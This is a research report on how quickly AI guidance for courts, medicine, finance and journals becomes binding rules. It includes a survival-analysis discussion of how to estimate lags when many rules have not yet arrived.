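| US brokers and advisers, predictive analytics | None before the July 2023 proposal | None; proposal withdrawn June 2025 | Not applicable | Over 4 years |
| US brokers, generative AI | FINRA notice, June 2024 | None | Over 2 years 5 months | Over 4 years |
| UK banks' models | PRA principles, May 2023 | None | Over 3 years 6 months | Over 4 years |
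| US insurers outside Colorado | NAIC principles, August 2020 | No general AI rule; bulletins in about half the states | Over 6 years 3 months | Over 4 years |
| Colorado life insurers | NAIC principles, August 2020 | 14 November 2023 | 3 years 3 months | 11½ months |

### When advice is enough

Financial supervisors have more power over their firms than a bar association or a medical society has over its members, but they have mostly not used it to make AI rules. One reason is that they did not need rules to get firms to follow their guidance. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed officials and people in regulated industries for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, and found that whether firms follow nonbinding guidance depends largely on their relationship with the agency. A firm that needs an agency's approval, or that deals with the same officials year after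 year, has good reason to follow their advice even when it thinks it could win in court. Its compliance staff often want to follow it as well.

Large banks fit that description better than almost anyone, since examiners may work with them all year round. That also explains why neither supervisors nor banks were asking for a binding version of SR 11-7. A validator who tells a profitable trading desk that its model is faulty needs something to cite, and for fifteen years that was the Federal Reserve's letter. The supervisors already had what they wanted, so they had little reason to spend years on a regulation, and the banks' lobbyists wanted the letter gone.

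Earlier guidance relieving the pressure for a rule cannot be the whole explanation. The SEC's proposal had no such guidance, and it still failed, because it was very broad and control of the commission changed. Home valuation models had both guidance and an order from Congress, and the rule took almost fifteen years.

Regulators can also withdraw guidance easily, even when firms obey it. The bank agencies replaced SR 11-7 in a day, which surprised many people who had organised their work around it. The US health department, by contrast, needed a public proposal, a comment period and twelve months to remove its AI transparency rule, and it had to respond to objections. Colorado's commissioner would also need a formal rule-making to replace his regulation.

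Large banks may keep their validators and annual reviews anyway, because they have already paid for the systems, regulators can still act against unsafe practices, and foreign supervisors still expect something similar. But a bank that ended its annual model reviews in May 2026 broke no rule. Unless one of those models fails badly, only the bank and its examiners are likely to know that the reviews stopped.

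## What predicts faster hardening?

The fastest binding rules on AI came from gatekeepers that could act alone and faced the problem directly, such as judges who were receiving briefs full of invented cases. Rules also came sooner when they were easy to follow and someone could check compliance in minutes. Other factors predict speed less well. A visible failure helps mainly when someone already has a remedy to propose. The number of procedural steps sets a minimum time, and opposition stops a rule when the opponent holds a veto. An existing duty or the example of peers can speed up a rule or make it seem unnecessary. The difficulty of defining AI is mostly a drafting problem.

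These judgments rest on a few dozen cases, most of which differ in several ways at once. Political scientists have studied some of the same factors in larger samples, mainly of US states, cities and federal agencies, and their results provide a check on them.

### A visible failure

The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the usual definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and it affects a particular place or group. Officials learn of it at about the same time as the public, so they cannot manage the news before it gets out.

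Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and used congressional hearings to measure attention. Earthquake hearings dealt with preparing for the next one, because seismologists and engineers brought proposals. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby, and those hearings dealt mostly with relief. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass an oil spill law it had failed to agree on for more than a decade.

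The professions show the same pattern. Exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers when the flash crash came, so the SEC only had to extend them to single shares. Simes had proposed trial registration eighteen years before the paroxetine lawsuit. Judge Starr issued his order three days after *Mata* reached the front page without such preparation, because the remedy was obvious. A named lawyer had signed the brief, so a court could make signers promise to check their filings. Errors in AI-drafted clinical notes are much harder to trace, and no medical board appears to have written a comparable rule.

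Some conspicuous failures do not lead regulators to make guidance binding. In 2012, a year after the Federal Reserve's letter on models, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives while a new risk model with spreadsheet errors understated the risk. Regulators fined the bank under their existing powers but did not make the letter binding.

This predictor also looks stronger in hindsight, because anyone who starts from a rule can usually find an earlier failure. The link is weaker when we start from the failures and look forward. By November 2025, Charlotin had listed about 500 decisions on invented citations, but no federal appeals court had an AI rule. According to Colorado Politics (2026), the Tenth Circuit saw its first case of AI misuse that December and its second in February 2026. It drafted its rule that September.

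The federal evidence committee is trying to prepare for deepfakes before they cause a failure in court. Furman explains that it decided not to propose a rule yet because courts have seen so few. Fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the issue, out of nearly 1,000 surveyed according to Overly's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026). The committee is still refining a draft to hold in reserve. Under the draft, a party who calls a recording fake must first produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side must then show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta about such evidence, but also notes that there have been few cases. Having a text ready would save drafting time, but publication,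 comment and the later approvals would still take more than two years.

### A gatekeeper that can act alone

A body that can make rules without anyone else's consent can act as soon as it wants to. After ChatGPT's release, conference organisers and journal editors took five to eight weeks to act, and Judge Starr and NIH took six to seven months. Ontario, where one committee writes the rules for the whole province, took two years. New York and Florida took three and a half years.

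A single judge can be enough to make AI rules binding, as happened in one Colorado city. Thornton Municipal Court's *Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Pleadings, Motions, and While in Court Proceedings* (2026), in force since 14 May 2026, lets the judge reject a pleading if the court is spending too long working out its basis. She also bars people from consulting AI during a hearing if their reliance on it causes delays. She amended the policy eleven weeks later.

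But many bodies with the power to act alone have not used it. Singapore's central bank could have issued a binding notice at any time since 2018. FINRA could have proposed a rule for brokers, and each US medical board licenses its own doctors. The gatekeepers that moved quickly were mostly protecting their own time. Judges had to look for cases that did not exist, arXiv's moderators faced thousands of extra requests, and NIH received dozens of applications from single investigators. A medical board, by contrast, gets no extra work when an AI tool harms a patient unless someone complains.

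Hardening also depends on control over the people the guidance applies to. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Mingyan Liu, 2026) compares two voluntary US frameworks from the same administration. One is the cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, published in 2014. Each federal agency already had an official responsible for security and an inspector who audited it every year. In 2016 the inspectors' audit questions were rearranged to follow the framework, with no new law. In 2017 a presidential order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and agencies that did badly risked trouble with their technology budgets.

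The White House published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and said it wanted Congress to make the principles law. It circulated a draft bill in 2015. Industry said the bill would slow innovation, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu's explanation is that the government controls its own agencies' budgets but is not Facebook's customer. That fits, but the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private companies, so it became binding only for organisations the government already controlled. Ohio and several other states have since encouraged compliance, without requiring it, by giving companies that follow such standards a defence against data breach lawsuits.

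### Few procedural steps

American administrative lawyers have long argued that Congress, presidents and courts require so many analyses and reviews of federal agencies that rule-making has "ossified". Jason and Susan Yackee tested this in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Their results mostly contradicted the theory, as agencies issued plenty of rules and finished them fairly quickly. Extra procedures were associated with faster completion, although that effect weakened, and might reverse, the longer a proposal was pending.

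In 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the 58 significant workplace standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years. GAO blamed the delays on added procedural requirements, changing priorities and the strict test that courts apply to OSHA's evidence.

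Both findings can be right. The Yackees' sample includes many routine rules that nobody fights, while OSHA's significant standards cost employers money and often end in court. The Yackees' sample also leaves out rules that officials never started because the process looked hopeless. A procedural step takes a few months by itself, but it also gives opponents a chance to intervene, so how much a long procedure delays a rule depends on who opposes it.

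### The Tenth Circuit and Rule 707

Two proposals from the federal courts allow a nearly controlled comparison of how procedure affects speed, because both concerned AI in litigation and judges in the same judiciary handled them at about the same time. The Tenth Circuit's rule takes effect about three and a half months after the court published its draft. Rule 707, on machine evidence, would have needed 28 months from publication even if every committee had approved it. It now needs at least 52, because the evidence committee agreed that its revised text would have to go out for comment again. The length of the national procedure accounts for roughly two years of the difference, and disagreement about the rule's content accounts for another two.

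But they differ in several ways besides procedure. Rule 707 dealt with a harder question and would have bound far more courts. It would also have made prosecutors and companies pay for experts, whereas the Tenth Circuit's certificate adds little work for lawyers, who already had to check their citations. The Tenth Circuit received only a few comments, while the evidence committee received more than 70 and held two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

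Four other proposals help to separate these differences.

| Proposal | Who decides | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, certificate of human checking | One appeals court | A few comments | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Fifth Circuit, nearly the same certificate | One appeals court | Lawyers objected | Dropped in 2024 |
| Federal Rule 707, AI evidence without an expert | National committees | More than 70 comments, mixed | Held back; December 2029 if nothing else goes wrong |
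| Utah Rule 707, machine-generated evidence | State legislature | Courts' own committee disliked the drafting | Passed in early 2026 |
| Federal Rule 609, past convictions | National committees | 15 comments, all but one strongly in favour | Stalled after committee approval |
| Federal Rule 902, tribal records | National committees | Tribes that replied were in favour | Out for comment; December 2028 at the earliest |

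The Fifth and Tenth Circuits used the same short procedure and almost the same wording for their proposed AI rules. The Fifth Circuit's text, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that all its output, including citations and legal analysis, had been reviewed. The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposal and the Tenth Circuit did not, so a short procedure is not enough to ensure a binding rule.

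Utah shows how procedure affects the outcome when the subject is the same. Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes* (2026) records that most of the judges surveyed wanted to wait for the federal rule on AI evidence, so the courts' committee did nothing. The legislature then passed a resolution creating a state Rule 707, which largely repeats Utah's existing test for experts, so the subject was not too hard to legislate on. The federal proposal stalled about three weeks after the committee's discussion.

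A proposed change to Rule 902 that has nothing to do with AI gives a baseline for how long the national procedure takes. In 2024 a judge in Oklahoma suggested adding Indian tribes to the governments whose sealed records need no further proof that they are genuine. Hardly anyone objected, but the change cannot take effect until more than four years after he suggested it. We can therefore infer little about AI from a four-year lag in a national evidence rule. Bloomberg Law saw an advantage in the wait for Rule 707, because it may show whether the problem is big enough to need the rule.

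### An existing duty that can be extended

A rule-maker who can attach a new requirement to an existing duty has less to draft and defend. NIH presented its ban on AI in peer review as a clarification of confidentiality rules. Italy's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law to restrict ChatGPT four months after its release, long before the AI Act became law.

An existing duty that can be extended to AI can also remove the reason for a new rule. The ABA, FINRA and Britain's FCA all said that existing duties already covered AI, as did the lawyers who opposed the Fifth Circuit's proposal. Such a duty therefore predicts quick guidance better than it predicts a quick binding rule.

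Soft guidance seems to harden faster when the old duty is visibly failing. A federal court in Colorado fined two defence lawyers $3,000 each, calling this the least severe sanction that would deter them. It then found a misattributed principle and a mis-cited case in another of their filings. The court wrote that its earlier sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and ordered the defence to explain itself by 8 April 2026. The clerk of the Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, gave much the same reason for the new rule.

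Professions cannot quickly make AI guidance binding by extending an existing duty if specialists disagree about which duty to extend, as they do in evidence law. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School thinks American evidence rules mostly cope with AI, because experts must show that their tools are reliable. But no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports that he looks to the rule against hearsay for a solution. The evidence committee thinks that rule probably does not apply, since hearsay doctrine relies on cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee also declined to extend the rule on experts, which it had amended only in 2023.

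### Peers that have already acted

Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry introduced the standard method for studying this in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990). For each year from 1964 to 1986, they estimated what made US states without a lottery adopt one that year. Weak state finances raised the chance of adoption, as did each neighbouring state that already had a lottery. A large fundamentalist population lowered it.

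In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied why governments adopt one another's policies, using three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, worried about losing business to their neighbours, copied larger cities, and responded to pressure from state governments. The effect of copying faded fastest. Smaller cities were more likely to copy and less likely to learn from earlier adopters.

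Adoption is quick where a ready text circulates, as the insurance commissioners' bulletin did. Some AI rules are plainly copied. *Standing Order Establishing Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from a federal judge in the District of New Mexico, and *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, from the chief judge of the Western District of Oklahoma, open with the same paragraph almost word for word. Both make filers name the AI tool they used.

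Peers can also delay binding rules. Utah's judges waited for a federal rule that never came. After the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed AI rule, several law scholars told Law360 they hoped other courts would follow its example, and no federal appeals court adopted an AI rule for more than two years.

A cluster of similar rules doesn't prove peer influence either. New York, Florida and Connecticut all acted within a few weeks of mid-2026, but officials in all three had been reading about the same fake citations. Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter showed with a formal model in 2008 that governments learning only from their own experience can produce a pattern that looks like diffusion. The larger studies make peer influence likely in general, but it is hard to demonstrate for any single AI rule.

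### Cheap to obey and cheap to check

Requirements that are simple to meet and check give opponents little to complain about and officials little to argue over. For example, the Colorado judge's certificate comes with sample wording and does not count towards the page limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*. Researchers registered trials by filling in a form, and NIH can enforce its limit of six applications by counting them.

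Costly rules took longer or were dropped. New Jersey's anaesthesia standard required hospitals to buy equipment that most did not have, and it took over four years from the start of the campaign. The SEC proposed making brokers search nearly all their software for conflicts of interest, then withdrew the proposal.

The journals' disclosure rules are the main exception. Journals adopted them within weeks, even though editors cannot check compliance, because an author can comply by writing one sentence. Being easy to follow seems to be enough for a rule to be adopted quickly. Enforcement depends on how easy violations are to detect, which is why most of the known penalties in academia are for hidden phrases or references that do not exist.

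### Organised opposition

Opposition is the best-supported reason for a proposal to stall, but counting objectors is a poor way to measure it. Fourteen of the fifteen comments on the Rule 609 proposal, from defence lawyers, trial lawyers and magistrate judges, were strongly favourable, and the Justice Department voted for it. Law360 reported that the proposal stalled after the department changed its mind and senior judges intervened. In medicine, a large majority of commenters wanted to keep the AI transparency labels, but the health department removed them.

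One opponent who can withhold approval matters more than many who cannot. Opponents without a veto do best when they attack from both sides, as they did with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Rule 707 drew comments from the Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise, in *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), and from plaintiffs' lawyers at the American Association for Justice (AAJ). AAJ (2026) doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently and pointed out that the proposed explanatory note listed a mercury thermometer, which is not a machine, as an example of a simple scientific instrument.

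How much people organise also depends on how much a rule would burden them. The Tenth Circuit's comment period was quiet partly because its certificate requires so little, so this predictor is hard to separate from how light the rule's burden is.

### A technology that will not hold still

Rule-makers often say that AI is changing too fast to define. The US bank agencies gave this as their reason for leaving generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, and Law360 lists the definition of AI among the things that have slowed the judiciary's project.

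The evidence committee's drafts show the difficulty of defining AI. The redraft of Rule 707 uses a 2020 statute's definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The reserve rule on deepfakes takes its definition of generative AI from a 2023 executive order that the next president revoked, and the committee is still asking whether the rule should cover all AI.

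Other rule-makers avoided the problem by regulating what people hand in. Ontario's rule requires lawyers to vouch for the authorities they cite and does not mention AI. arXiv's ban depends on whether anyone checked the paper. Neither rule will need a new definition when a new kind of model arrives. Rapid change makes it hard to write rules about how a system works, but it explains little of the delay in cases where a rule-maker could have described the bad result instead.

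### Guidance that leads somewhere

The guidance itself might also show whether a binding rule will follow. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, separates two kinds of soft law in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. Iterative soft law moves towards binding rules in successive drafts, as European data protection principles did before the EU's privacy regulation. Substitutive soft law takes the place of enforcement and never leads to it. Floridi thinks international AI governance is mostly substitutive. Each declaration of a historic commitment without enforcement makes the next one less believable. Such declarations may also do harm, because people who think they are protected stop demanding protection.

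He offers four signs that a draft text will prepare for binding rules rather than substitute for them. The text has an expiry date or a built-in review, and it is presented as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable. It also gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors and sets up monitoring or reporting. A text with none of these signs is almost certainly a substitute, and one with all four may still fail if political will collapses. On this test, he classes the UNESCO recommendation and the declarations of the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi AI summits as substitutes. The OECD's AI principles, which are backed by peer review, arguably pass.

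In the professions, these signs predict almost the opposite of what happened. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter gave named people specific jobs and had examiners monitor them, but it never became a general rule. Singapore's 2026 guidelines add start dates and a planned consultation, and they are not binding either. Florida's 2024 ethics opinion gave lawyers specific duties but had few of the other signs, yet its advice on checking AI output became a court rule in under two and a half years. American anaesthetists announced no binding successor to their 1986 standards, but New Jersey had a regulation by 1989.

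This is probably because supervised firms obey guidance anyway. A bar opinion has no such force, so a court that wants obedience has to write a binding rule. Floridi's examples are also international, and hardly anybody could punish a state for ignoring a declaration. In a profession, another body can usually punish members for ignoring guidance, and it can adopt a text whatever the drafters intended. Floridi's signs are useful for measuring how serious drafters are about their guidance, but they leave out whether another body can enforce it.

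Floridi says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. Law comes close to providing such evidence, since dozens of bar opinions preceded the state rules of June 2026. But invented citations were also accumulating in those years, so the opinions may have contributed nothing. The professions therefore neither confirm nor refute his claim about repetition. His explanation of why European data protection hardened fits the professions better. He credits a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject.

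### Speed and strength

The rules adopted fastest often have a narrow scope or are soon relaxed or withdrawn. Judge Starr's order covered the lawyers in one courtroom, Harvard's monitoring standards covered nine hospitals, and the SEC's trading pauses began as a trial on the shares of the largest companies. *Science* eased its ban on AI text after ten months, and Magistrate Judge Fuentes withdrew his order after a year. By contrast, New York's rule for court papers took three and a half years and applies to everyone who files in the state.

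This pattern arises because a decision that affects few people needs few people's agreement, and a body that can issue a rule without outside approval can also cancel it that way. But a slow process does not necessarily produce binding rules. Singapore has spent eight years on guidelines that carry no penalty of their own.

A few rules were both quick and strong. Less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, NIH, the largest public funder of medical research, banned all its peer reviewers from using AI in reviews. Within a year of the release, Colorado's insurance commissioner could threaten life insurers' licences. Both already had the authority they needed, because NIH runs its own review panels and Colorado's legislature had passed the underlying law in 2021. Passing a law is the slow part, so a legislature that delegates power before a problem arrives lets regulators act sooner when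 it does.

Small early rules may also change the odds of larger ones. In an earlier study of anti-smoking laws (2006), Shipan and Volden tested whether city ordinances made a state law more likely, or less likely by relieving the pressure for one. They found that local laws did lead to state laws, depending on how professional the state legislature was and how strong its health advocates were. Florida seems to fit this pattern, since its Supreme Court wrote a statewide rule largely to replace the differing requirements of local circuits.

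When workers face grave danger, US law lets OSHA issue an emergency standard without the usual notice and comment, but the agency is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. GAO found that by 2012 OSHA had not used this power for nearly thirty years, partly because of the legal difficulties. In November 2021 OSHA used it to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested every week. The Supreme Court blocked the rule about ten weeks later.

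## How can a lag be estimated when many of the rules have not arrived?

Any estimate of a lag has to include the time that unfinished cases have already spent waiting. Of five American rule-makers that have worked on AI in litigation, three had acted by 5 December 2026, on average about 40 months after ChatGPT's release. Adding the waiting time of the other two to the total, while still dividing by three, raises the estimate to about 72 months. Classing Colorado's amendment as guidance raises it to 114. Five cases are far too few to settle the true lag, but they show how easily the arithmetic can mislead.

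### Why the average of finished cases is too low

Statisticians call a case censored when it is unfinished, which here means that no binding rule has arrived by the time of counting. *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) sets out the standard notation, which records two things about each case. The first is the observed time, Y = min(T, C), where T is the time to the event, here a binding rule, and C is the time to the end of observation. The second is a marker that equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With time in months, New York's entry is (42, 1) and California's is (48, 0), so California's final lag is unknown but longer than 48 months.

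*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) applies the same idea to Wikipedia citations of retracted papers. Many of these citations were still uncorrected when data collection ended on 24 October 2024. The analysis kept them, using the number of days each had gone uncorrected by that date.

| Rule-maker | Position on 5 December 2026 | Full months from 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
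| Colorado | Amendment in effect, 8 January 2026 | 37 |
| New York | Rule in effect, 1 June 2026 | 42 |
| Florida | Rule in effect, 15 June 2026 | 42 |
| California | Unfinished | 48 |
| Federal judiciary, Rule 707 | Unfinished | 48 |

The three finished cases average 40 months. That figure could not have exceeded 48, whatever the true average lag, because only 48 months had passed. It will rise as slower cases finish. If Rule 707 took effect on 1 December 2029, the earliest likely date, its lag would be 84 months and the average of the four finished cases would be 51.

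Treating the two unfinished cases as finished at 48 months gives an average of 43 months. This is still too low, because it assumes both rules arrived on the day of the count.

### Months of waiting per rule

The hazard rate is the chance that a rule arrives in the next period, here a month, given that it has not arrived yet. The simplest assumption is that this chance is the same every month. Call it h, let d be the number of rules that have arrived, and let T now stand for the total months that all the cases have spent waiting. The probability of the observed record is then proportional to

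h^d × e^(−hT)

because each rule contributes a factor of h and each month of waiting contributes a factor of e^(−h). The value of h that makes the record most probable is

h = d ÷ T

and the average lag is 1 ÷ h, or T ÷ d. In the example T is 37 + 42 + 42 + 48 + 48 = 217 months and d is 3. The hazard is about 1.4 per cent a month, and the average lag is about 72 months, or six years.

Colorado's amendment, however, changed only comments and a scope paragraph. If it is coded as soft guidance, Colorado is still waiting for a binding rule at 48 months, so T becomes 228 and d becomes 2. This coding decision raises the average lag by three and a half years, to 114 months.

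The 72-month figure is also inconsistent because it counts Colorado's comments but not the ones Florida adopted in October 2024. Counting both would give Florida a lag of almost 23 months and lower the estimate to 66. Only the strict figure of 114 fits the definition of a binding rule. Under that definition, California's lag would continue even if it adopted its current drafts, because they change only comments.

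With so few rules, chance can shift the estimates a great deal. The conventional 95 per cent interval is about 25 to 350 months for the 72-month estimate and about 32 to 940 months (78 years) for the 114-month estimate.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method in 1958 that does not assume a constant hazard. It estimates the share of cases still without a rule after each month. Whenever rules arrive, the analyst divides their number (d) by the number of cases still waiting just before (n), and multiplies the results together:

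S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

If Colorado's amendment counts, one of the five cases gets a rule in month 37, which leaves 80 per cent waiting. Two of the remaining four get rules in month 42, which leaves 40 per cent. The median lag, the point by which half the cases have a rule, is therefore 42 months. If Colorado's amendment does not count, two of the five cases get rules in month 42 and 60 per cent are still waiting at the end, so the median is longer than 48 months.

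Simple counting would have given the same percentages, because all five clocks started on the same day. The method is more useful when start dates differ, as in the finance table above. Seven subjects there have a date of first guidance, and two of them ended in binding rules, at 39 months (Colorado's life insurers) and 178 months (US home valuation models). The notice on generative AI from the brokers' regulator FINRA was only 29 months old in December 2026, so it is not counted at month 39. One of the six older subjects got binding rules that month, which leaves an estimated 83 per cent without them. Only two subjects had been followed as long as 178 months, and when one of them got binding rules the curve fell by half, to 42 per cent. The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve often depends on only a few cases.

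### A hazard that changes

A constant hazard, meaning that a pending rule is equally likely to be adopted at any time, is implausible because drafting and consultation take time. New York's courts had no realistic chance of adopting a statewide AI rule in January 2023. Rule 707 still needs so many approvals that it has effectively no chance of adoption until 2029.

One remedy is to assume a period in which no rule can arrive. Ontario's citation rule, the fastest in the record above to cover a whole province or state, took two years and a day. If we ignore the first 24 months, the waiting time in the example falls to 13 + 18 + 18 + 24 + 24 = 97 months. Dividing by three rules gives about 32 months, and adding back the 24 gives an average lag of about 56 months.

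Another remedy is to assume that the hazard rises in proportion to the time since ChatGPT's release, h(t) = a × t. The best estimate of a is the number of rules that have arrived divided by half the sum of the squared waiting times. The average lag is then √(π ÷ (2a)), which is 50 months for the five cases.

| Assumption about the hazard | Average lag if Colorado counts | Average lag if it does not | Chance of a rule within 12 months for a case still waiting at month 48 |
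|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 72 months | 114 months | 15% or 10% |
| Zero for 24 months, then constant | 56 months | 78 months | 31% or 20% |
| Rising in proportion to time | 50 months | 64 months | 34% or 22% |

In the last column, the first figure counts Colorado's amendment as a rule and the second does not. The last two assumptions give shorter lags because they put less weight on the early months, when hardly anyone could have acted. The five cases cannot show which assumption is right, and the estimated chance of a rule in the coming year ranges from 10 to 34 per cent. These percentages do not apply to Rule 707, which cannot take effect within a year.

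*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, gives some support for a rising hazard. It tracked each US state yearly until the state passed its first AI law, so states that never passed one were still counted. The likelihood of a first law rose each year, and was lower when unemployment or inflation was high. The data stop in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and several of the laws only set up committees or studies, so the result is better evidence that the hazard rises than of how large it is.

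### Proposals that will never become rules

Some proposals are dropped before they become rules, as the SEC's proposal on predictive analytics and the Fifth Circuit's proposed AI certificate were. Withdrawal and deliberate refusal are competing outcomes, which end the wait without producing a rule. The calculations so far leave them out because they are based on the assumption that every unfinished case will eventually finish.

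Accounts of Rule 707 differ on whether it belongs in this group. The abstract of Bellin's article, reproduced by Legal Theory Blog, says the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". The law firm Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee sent it back in June 2026 for revision and further study, along with the question of deepfakes. Proskauer's account fits the record better, since the evidence committee has a redraft.

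Suppose Rule 707 had failed on 7 May 2026, in month 41, and that Colorado's amendment counts. If an analyst recorded Rule 707 as unfinished rather than failed, only New York, Florida and California would remain in the calculation for month 42. Two of those three finished that month, so the estimated share of rule-makers without a rule would fall from 80 to 27 per cent, implying that 73 per cent had one. The real share is three out of five, or 60 per cent. The estimate is too high because the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a case that drops out has the same prospects as those that remain.

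The correct calculation treats withdrawal as a separate outcome. For each month, it multiplies the share of cases with neither a rule nor a withdrawal by the fraction of those cases that get a rule that month, then adds up the monthly results. Colorado contributes 20 per cent. After the withdrawal, 60 per cent of the cases are still waiting, and two-thirds of those get a rule in month 42, which adds 40 per cent and brings the total to the correct 60 per cent.

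An average lag over all proposals has no meaning when some fail for good, because a rule that never comes has no lag. It is better to give two figures, the share of cases that end in a rule and the time those cases take. The share is low among bills. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 1,116 AI-related state bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that most never reached a floor vote. Referral to a specialist committee was the main obstacle to reaching a vote, while agreement across parties decided which bills were enacted. Their model estimates whether a bill passes, but not how long it takes.

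A state where one AI bill fails may still pass another, and at least 40 states passed some AI bill in the period the UC Davis team covered. The Fifth Circuit could also draft another certificate. Withdrawal ends a proposal, but the body that withdrew it may still adopt a rule later, so researchers have to specify whether their dataset follows proposals or the bodies that make them. The same choice arises with guidance. In South Africa, Schwab and colleagues found only one candidate for their map, a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026 before adopting it.

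### Cases that copy one another

The five rule-makers are in the example because they acted on AI and someone wrote about it. That excludes dozens of states that did not act or were not written about, so the five are not a representative sample. They also dealt with different conduct. New York and Florida regulated court filings, Colorado and California turned to the general conduct code, and Rule 707 concerned evidence.

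The formulas also treat each case as separate evidence, although rule-makers read one another's texts. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared the advice on AI that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued to schools. Of these documents, 78 per cent cited TeachAI, a non-profit organisation that publishes model guidance, and some copied its text almost word for word. The documents also cited other states 61 times, mostly a few early ones such as Oregon and Washington. The documents' priorities bore no relation to a state's demographics, resources or politics.

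If ten states adopt the same template within a year, their adoptions are closer to one decision than to ten, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. An analyst can allow for this by grouping states that share a source text and recalculating the estimate many times with whole groups left out or repeated. Grouping by geography would probably miss much of the copying, because a non-profit's template can reach every state at once, and Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect from a neighbouring state's adoption of an AI law.

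### What published measures do with unfinished cases

The closest thing to a published index is the Governance Lag Index from Failure-First, a project on how AI systems and robots fail. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) defines it with four dates: the first documentation of a failure, the first non-binding framework that addresses it, the first legislation, and the first power to enforce that legislation. The index is the sum of the three gaps between these dates, which equals the time from the first date to the last.

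Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* applies the index to 90 events, of which only nine had reached enforcement. The median lag for those nine was 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years, and the post lists this as AI's lag in a table alongside aviation, nuclear power and medicines. The post reports the 81 unfinished events, but the median excludes them, so the typical lag is probably longer. The comparison is also uneven, because the aviation figure of 12 to 36 months measures how long an established regulator takes to approve a new type of aircraft.

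Wedd's paper is more careful about its main example, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. It reports a lag of more than 40 months that had not ended as of March 2026, and describes the index as needing validation. A later version of the dataset has 133 entries, but Failure-First describes only one of its lags as fully computable, down from nine in the earlier version. The two versions cannot be using the same test for a finished case, so the 5.6-year median is not reliable until that test is settled.

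*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) bases a simulation on a single finished case, using the 610 days from ChatGPT's release to the AI Act's entry into force as the legislative lag. The calculation excludes jurisdictions with no law. In the simulation, passing the law a year earlier reduces the social burden by 64 per cent, while halving the two-year roll-out reduces it by 30 per cent.

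### A dataset that would do better

A better dataset would follow every US state and several other countries, including places where nothing has happened. Each entry would pair a rule-maker with one kind of conduct, such as checking AI-assisted court filings, to avoid averaging evidence rules with conduct codes. It would record the dates of first guidance, formal proposal, consultation, adoption, effect and first enforcement, and of any withdrawal or refusal. Proskauer's timeline for Rule 707, which gives the day of each step, shows that such dates are available. Researchers could then estimate the hazard separately for drafting, consultation and approval.

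Recording that a rule does not exist takes as much care as recording one that does. Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence only after a full search of official sources and a check by an outside expert, and marked anything less as uncertain. Their map covers a single day, so it does not measure lags. Existing databases also need checking before use. The UC Davis team found that nearly 400 of 1,500 bills in a national database of state AI legislation had nothing to do with AI.

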